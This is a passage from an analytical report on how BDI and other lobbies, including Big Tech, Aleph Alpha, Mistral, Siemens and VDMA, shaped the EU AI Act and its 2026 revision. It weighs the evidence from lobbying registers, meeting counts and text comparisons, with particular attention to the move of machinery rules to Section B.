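Industry had more support in Parliament. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reported that the European People's Party, which includes Merz's Christian Democrats, wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors. The liberal Renew group favoured broad exemptions for industrial and business-to-business AI, and the European Conservatives and Reformers sought relief for systems that do not affect safety. Together the three groups nearly had a majority. Ten governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, made the more modest request that the EU clarify how the AI Act overlapped with machinery law and set more realistic deadlines.

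Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March and entered the negotiations wanting to move all twelve Section A laws. This position was close to BDI's February request and went much further than Germany's written comments.

At the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair on 19 April, Merz promised to push for lighter EU rules on AI and, where possible, to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket" (Rinke and Burger, 2026, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*). Germany had moved from seeking less duplication within the AI Act to seeking to remove industrial AI from it. Merz spoke more than three weeks after Parliament's vote, so his speech cannot explain Parliament's position.

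BDI made a similar demand while the three institutions were negotiating. Its deputy director general, Holger Lösch, said that the AI Act should not cover applications already regulated under machinery law. The statement focused on machines and robotics, whereas BDI's February paper had covered every product in Annex I. The narrower demand is much closer to the eventual result. The statement is undated, so it is unclear whether BDI or Merz spoke first.

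The chancellor's speech did not win over the Council. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were heading for open conflict with Parliament. The trilogue at the end of April failed over how to treat high-risk AI in products that sectoral laws already cover, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026).

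Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. The transfer of machinery to Section B met a key German demand that had become one of the main sticking points, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Parliament's lead negotiator, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, described "a major battle" in which Parliament had wanted to move twelve laws but the Council had accepted only one.

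Kokalari also denied that the change was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained about confusing rules for machines. She had an interest in presenting the deal as European. But the joint request from ten governments supports her account of the underlying problem, even though those governments did not ask for machinery to be removed from Section A.

Merz got much less than he had asked for, since the other eleven laws stayed in Section A. But machinery was the product group Germany had fought for, so its success was greater than the number of laws moved suggests. According to Köver, the European consumer organisation BEUC objected that the change weakened protection against machines whose failure could injure people. BEUC also feared that the Commission could use its new power over overlapping rules to remove more AI systems from the Act without a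 new law.

Schneider and Baltz's method would count Germany's shift towards BDI's position on machinery as a success for BDI. The shift followed questions from industry, so industry probably had some influence. But Orgalim and Parliament were pushing in the same direction, so the sequence of events cannot show how much BDI contributed. Germany also needed Parliament's pressure to secure the result, and the approaching August deadline gave the Council a reason to compromise.

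### The German implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but a national law has to decide which authorities enforce it. Germany was late with that law. In its February comments to the Council of the EU, it asked for more time to set up national supervision, or for a pause before the Commission could begin infringement proceedings.

The digital ministry published a first draft of the law implementing the AI Act on 12 September 2025. BDI wanted central, lean and user-friendly supervision and a stronger role for the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Its register entry, *Zügige Umsetzung des Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung vorantreiben* (2025), also called for a new digital regulator under the digital ministry and for sectoral authorities to keep their responsibilities.

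The government's bill, Bundestag paper 21/4594, meets much of this request. It makes the Network Agency the central supervisor and leaves product authorities in charge of their own sectors. BDI welcomed both choices in its comments of 13 March 2026, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689* (2026), along with a coordination centre at the agency and an independent chamber there for areas sensitive for fundamental rights. BDI preferred the chamber to supervision by data protection authorities, which it described as inexperienced in product regulation and rather sceptical of innovation.

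However, the choice of the Network Agency is weak evidence that BDI influenced the government. BDI called it a pragmatic solution, given the short deadlines. An existing agency with technical staff was an obvious candidate for a government that was already late.

The bill is also less centralised than BDI wanted. The German states supervise AI used by their own public bodies, which BDI feared would lead to conflicting interpretations. The financial regulator BaFin supervises high-risk AI in banking and insurance. BDI wanted BaFin to cover credit scoring outside the financial sector too, so that one authority would supervise all credit scoring systems. It also wanted the Federal Motor Transport Authority to be responsible for radar sensors in cars, because these can fall under both sections of Annex I.

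BDI also asked for a council of industry experts and more sector specialists on the agency's scientific panel, which would have given industry a permanent voice in enforcement. It wanted authorities to treat sanctions as a secondary task, and it objected to their power to classify a system as high-risk when the manufacturer disagreed. It considered the planned review after three years too late.

BDI had sent the digital ministry a seven-page paper on 10 October 2025, between the first draft and the government's bill. The changes made after October did not all suit BDI. By BDI's account, the bill was the first version to let the Network Agency advise companies on whether an individual system is high-risk, which BDI broadly welcomed. But it was also the first to contain specific fines, which BDI wanted to limit to what enforcement strictly required.

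In March 2026 BDI was still urging legislators to pass the bill quickly. It sent its comments to Bundestag members and parliamentary groups, and to the ministries for labour, digital affairs and economic affairs. The register entry gives the recipients and dates, but not whether any recipient acted on BDI's advice.

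## How BDI compares with Big Tech, Aleph Alpha, Mistral and Siemens

Many other lobbies wanted the same changes as BDI. In 2023 Google and Microsoft shared several of its demands, and Aleph Alpha's contact with German ministers that year is better documented than BDI's. In 2026 the law moved machinery to Section B, the minimum VDMA had demanded. BDI was one of the larger lobbies in Brussels and Berlin throughout, but its declared spending covers everything it works on, so the figures cannot show how much effort it put into AI.

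### Spending, staff and meetings

In Germany, BDI declared lobbying costs of €9.55 to €9.56 million for 2025 and the equivalent of 38.75 full-time lobbyists, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie e.V* (2026). It declared about €8.8 million for 2023 (register version of 2 June 2025) and about €7.8 million for 2024 (version of 19 December 2025). The 2026 entry lists 162 legislative projects, including railway construction and the training of lorry drivers. Split equally, the 2025 budget would be about €59,000 per project.

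That is about as much as Aleph Alpha spent on all its lobbying in Germany. For 2025, the company declared €50,001 to €60,000 in spending and half a full-time post, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026). Siemens declared about €1.2 million for October 2024 to September 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Both figures cover periods after the first law passed, so they exclude what either company spent while legislators were negotiating it.

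The EU has its own register, with different rules. LobbyFacts, a database run by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, collects the register's data. The table uses the LobbyFacts figures for 8 September 2023 in the spreadsheet *Hydrogen lobby (and other sectors)*. The meeting counts are running totals and cover all subjects.

| Organisation | Meetings with the Commission | Lobbyists (full-time equivalent) | Declared annual spending |
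|---|---|---|---|
| BusinessEurope | 408 | 30 | €4 million |
| Google | 340 | 8.7 | €5.5 million |
| Meta | 205 | 17.05 | €8 million |
| Microsoft | 192 | 3.95 | €5 million |
| BDI | 172 | 17.05 | €3.5 million |
| Siemens | 80 | 7.75 | €2.75 million |
| VDMA | 44 | 20.25 | €3.5 million |

BDI had nearly as many meetings as Microsoft and about four times as many as VDMA, which had more lobbyists and the same budget. BDI could also reach the Commission through BusinessEurope, which had more meetings than any company in the table.

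BDI still declared lobbying spending of at least €3.5 million in the EU register in May 2026, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Microsoft declared €7 million, Apple €8 million, Amazon €9 million and Meta more than €10 million. The machinery change therefore did not follow any visible rise in BDI's Brussels spending. BDI's German spending rose by more than a fifth between 2024 and 2025, but that figure covers all subjects, and a new government took office in 2025.

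None of the EU figures is very reliable. LobbyControl warns that the EU register is not legally binding and that many organisations declare too little, while others declare implausibly large sums. After a complaint about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially understated their spending.

### Big Tech's demands in 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, was the watchdogs' first major investigation of the final negotiations. It combined records of lobby meetings with documents obtained through freedom of information requests, including position papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to EU governments. It does not name BDI, but BDI's papers from that summer and autumn contain several of the same demands.

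| Issue | BDI | Big Tech | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Drop Parliament's duties | Google: regulate only the most capable models, in high-risk uses | Basic duties for most models, more for those with systemic risk |
| Exemptions under Annex III | No waiting for a regulator's answer | Microsoft: assess internally, show the result on request | Providers decide, but must document and register |
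| Copyright summary | Drop | Google and Microsoft: drop | Kept and extended |
| Labelling | Deepfakes only | Google: deepfakes; Microsoft: images, audio and video | Deepfakes, some texts and machine-readable marking |

The exemption for harmless Annex III systems was BDI's clearest success in the first law, but BDI was not its only supporter. Microsoft supported Parliament's version and, like BDI, objected to the duty to notify authorities. Uber complained that the draft treated all AI used in employment as high-risk. The Commission then proposed a compromise based on self-assessment. Parliament's legal service warned that this would give companies wide discretion to decide whether the rules applied to them, and more than a hundred civil society organisations called it a dangerous loophole. Negotiators still agreed on the principle in late October. BDI may have helped, but Microsoft's support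 and the Commission's proposal could have been enough without BDI.

BDI agreed with Google and Microsoft that regulation should focus on how a model is used. But BDI wanted model providers to share information with the companies that build on their models, while Google and Microsoft mainly wanted to limit what they had to disclose.

Big Tech also seems to have had better information. Microsoft sent governments an updated position on 13 October 2023, arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable models. The negotiators' plan for a special tier for such models became public only on 17 October. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its own wording beside the texts of the three institutions. BDI's article-by-article paper was less ambitious, since BDI mostly chose among those three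 texts.

Big Tech lobbied Parliament most heavily before Parliament settled its position. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to 12 October, when the data were collected, and 225 of them took place before the June vote. Two-thirds of the 277 were with companies and trade associations, compared with 56 percent between 2019 and 2022. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings. The count includes only meetings whose titles refer to AI, so it might omit general conversations about digital policy.

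### Why one count gives 86 percent and another 78

Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Industry's share was therefore just under 87 percent. *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a statement Corporate Europe Observatory issued during the final negotiations, gives the share as 86 percent.

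In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the share for 2023 at 78 percent. It gave no number of meetings and did not explain the change. The likeliest reason is that the first count came out in November and the second could cover the whole year. But the share could fall that far only if the later meetings were much less dominated by industry. If officials held 40 more meetings, for example, only about 23 of them could have been with industry:

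(84 + 23) / (97 + 40) = 107 / 137 ≈ 78%.

The organisation may also have classified some meetings differently the second time. Both figures show that industry had far more access than civil society, but neither measures BDI's own access. Any meetings BDI had on AI that year would count towards industry's share, along with Google's.

### Aleph Alpha in Berlin and Mistral in Paris

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2024 that the start-ups Aleph Alpha, from Germany, and Mistral, from France, had "tipped the scales" on general-purpose models. It based this on investigations by LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France. Its account does not mention BDI.

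Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in August. LobbyControl obtained the company's lobbying papers, in which it insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. The government adopted the same view and defended it in its joint paper with France and Italy in November.

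Mistral's access was just as striking for a company founded in April 2023 with only 22 employees. Just over two months later, it met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. It also attended a dinner with President Macron at the Elysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, Dust, wrote afterwards that "the highest instance of the state" had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before.

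Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former state secretary for digital affairs. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former colleagues in government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and French senators criticised the apparent conflict of interest. In 2022, while still in office, O had called for more regulation of AI. A year later he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would harm competitiveness.

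The evidence of Aleph Alpha's influence is much stronger than any evidence connecting BDI to the joint paper. It shows how many meetings Aleph Alpha held, when and with whom, and that the government's position matched the company's lobbying papers. It still does not prove that the company changed the government's mind. In April 2023, before the June-to-November meetings, officials in Habeck's ministry had already recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because of the media attention. The government also had economic reasons to support a German competitor to OpenAI. BDI asked for lighter rules in July, while Aleph Alpha was holding its meetings, so the timing does not show which of them, if either, influenced the government.

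Neither company got the full exemption for models that its arguments implied, but both found the result acceptable. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis called it "fine" and said that a lot of work had significantly improved it at the end. Neither comment addresses the accusation of privileged access. The main argument in the companies' defence is economic. O wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European large language models.

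In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act had seen Big Tech lobby less towards the end, since Mistral was doing the "dirty work". Whether or not Mistral was a front, American companies also benefited from the rules that European start-ups had helped to soften.

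### What the 2026 text comparison proves

The watchdogs turned to the second law in January 2026, in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). They set the Commission's proposals for the Digital Omnibus, which also covered data protection, beside the lobbying papers of technology companies and their associations. On the AI Act they found three matches:

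- **Registration:** DigitalEurope, a technology association, wanted to abolish the register of AI systems. Dot Europe, another association, asked for an exemption for systems that providers judged not to pose a significant risk. The Commission proposed the exemption.
- **Delay:** DigitalEurope and CCIA, a third association, wanted high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards or guidance were ready. Meta wanted a pause in the whole Act. The Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for Annex III systems.
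- **Sensitive data:** Google wanted companies to be able to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The Commission proposed wider permission.

BDI shared the first two aims, and the German government also wanted a delay. Each lobby could point to an equally good match between its own demands and the proposal, but they cannot all have been decisive. A match on a demand as common as a delay therefore proves little about any one lobby's influence.

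The comparison also covers only changes the Commission had proposed and the lobbyists who had wanted them, so it leaves out demands that failed. LobbyControl reports that Meta, for instance, later complained that the Digital Omnibus fell "significantly short" and called for a complete overhaul of EU digital law.

The watchdogs' best-documented example concerns data protection. On 16 August 2025 Google asked the German government to let companies refuse requests for personal data that would take disproportionate effort to answer. The government then pushed for limits on such requests, and the Commission proposed some. But the Commission's text refers to people who abuse their right to see their data, which is a different test from Google's. Google may have helped put the issue on the agenda without supplying the wording. The watchdogs concluded that lobbying by insurers, rather than Big Tech,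 had mainly driven the weaker rules on automated decisions.

There is also evidence that companies had more access than civil society while the Commission was drafting the package. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants in five Commission workshops. Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

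The technology lobby got only part of what it wanted in the final law. Legislators kept the delay but restored the duty to register, a mixed result that von Eynern and Schnock also note in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*. BDI won and lost on the same two points as Big Tech, which makes their influence even harder to tell apart.

### Siemens, VDMA and industrial AI

The watchdogs' January analysis does not cover the machinery change, which the Commission had not proposed. German industry was much more prominent than Big Tech in the dispute over that change, but German industry included at least three separate lobbies.

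Siemens's chief executive tied the company's investment to changes in the law. Governments take such warnings seriously because they want the factories and jobs. BDI can warn that companies will invest elsewhere, but it has no investment of its own to withhold. Siemens also has good reason to lobby for itself, because it can act within BDI only through trade associations.

Siemens was among the companies that lobbied hardest to weaken the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. Siemens executives were with Chancellor Merz at the Hannover trade fair when he called for relief for industrial AI. The article says Germany led the push for the machinery change. It does not mention BDI and cites no lobbying papers or private meetings that would show what Siemens contributed.

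Weeks after the May 2026 deal, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, as its special envoy for industrial AI. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak objected that a company that had fought against AI rules applying to it would now help decide how Europe adopted AI. The Commission replied that it had checked for conflicts of interest, but did not publish its findings. The post is unpaid and ends in March 2027, and Snabe agreed to suspend roles at Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai until then. The appointment gives Siemens's chairman a direct voice in what the Commission does next, although it came too late to explain the deal.

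The demands of VDMA, the machine builders' association, matched the law most closely. Its minimum demand was to move the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, which legislators did. BDI's February paper had asked for Section B treatment for every product, so at first sight BDI got only a twelfth of what it wanted.

The formula from Schneider and Baltz's study gives a different answer. The Commission proposed moving none of the twelve laws out of Section A, and the final law moved one. BDI wanted all twelve moved, so its score is |12 − 0| − |12 − 1| = 1. VDMA's minimum demand was to move one, which gives |1 − 0| − |1 − 1| = 1. Both associations get full credit for the same move, as would any other lobby that had asked for machinery to leave Section A.

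BDI and VDMA would each have made a demand covering machinery even without the other, though BDI's was broader, so asking which of them was necessary would not help much. They are also hard to separate as organisations, because VDMA's president, Bertram Kawlath, is one of the BDI vice-presidents listed in the Lobbyregister. When BDI narrowed its public demand to machines and robotics in the spring, it may have been adopting its member VDMA's priority, adjusting to what the Council might accept, or both.

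Another, simpler explanation for the match with VDMA's demand is that machinery was an obvious place to compromise. Parliament wanted to move twelve laws, the Council none, and machinery was Germany's priority. A lobby whose minimum demand is the smallest concession likely to end a dispute will often get it, whether or not it influenced the negotiators.

### The critics and industry's answer

Most critics did not single out BDI. Corporate Europe Observatory blamed Big Tech, Aleph Alpha and Mistral for the first law, along with the governments that supported them. The January 2026 analysis blamed Big Tech and its associations, and criticised the German government over data protection. Van Sparrentak criticised Siemens. LobbyControl's 2026 ranking lists BDI among the biggest-spending general business lobbies, in a chapter that accuses such groups of pushing for deregulation, but the chapter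 does not connect BDI to any clause of the AI Act. These omissions are weak evidence that BDI played a small role, because investigators who look for Big Tech are less likely to find a manufacturers' association.

BEUC objected to the machinery change because of the risk of injury. European trade unions also opposed it, using a forklift truck as their example. Industry replied that machine safety law already covers the risk, which was also BDI's reason for wanting machinery out of the AI Act.

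Industry has a good case on physical injury. A forklift that uses AI to detect people in its path will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules, whether a conventional program or a trained model controls the brakes. But nobody can say whether the protection will match the AI Act's until the Commission writes the detailed AI requirements into machinery law.

Industry's answer also leaves out the employer's duty to inform workers before using such a forklift. The machinery change removed this duty from the AI Act, and the Commission does not have to restore it.

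A civil society coalition that included Amnesty International and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objected more broadly, calling the Digital Omnibus "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history", as quoted by LobbyControl. Machine safety law does not address most of this complaint, because testing whether a forklift stops in time does not show whether hiring software discriminates. On fundamental rights, BDI argued instead that data protection law already required a similar assessment. But the coalition was criticising the Commission's package of November 2025, which included major changes to data protection and left machinery in Section A. So its criticism applies more directly to the delay for hiring and credit-scoring systems, which BDI wanted to be longer, than to the machinery change.
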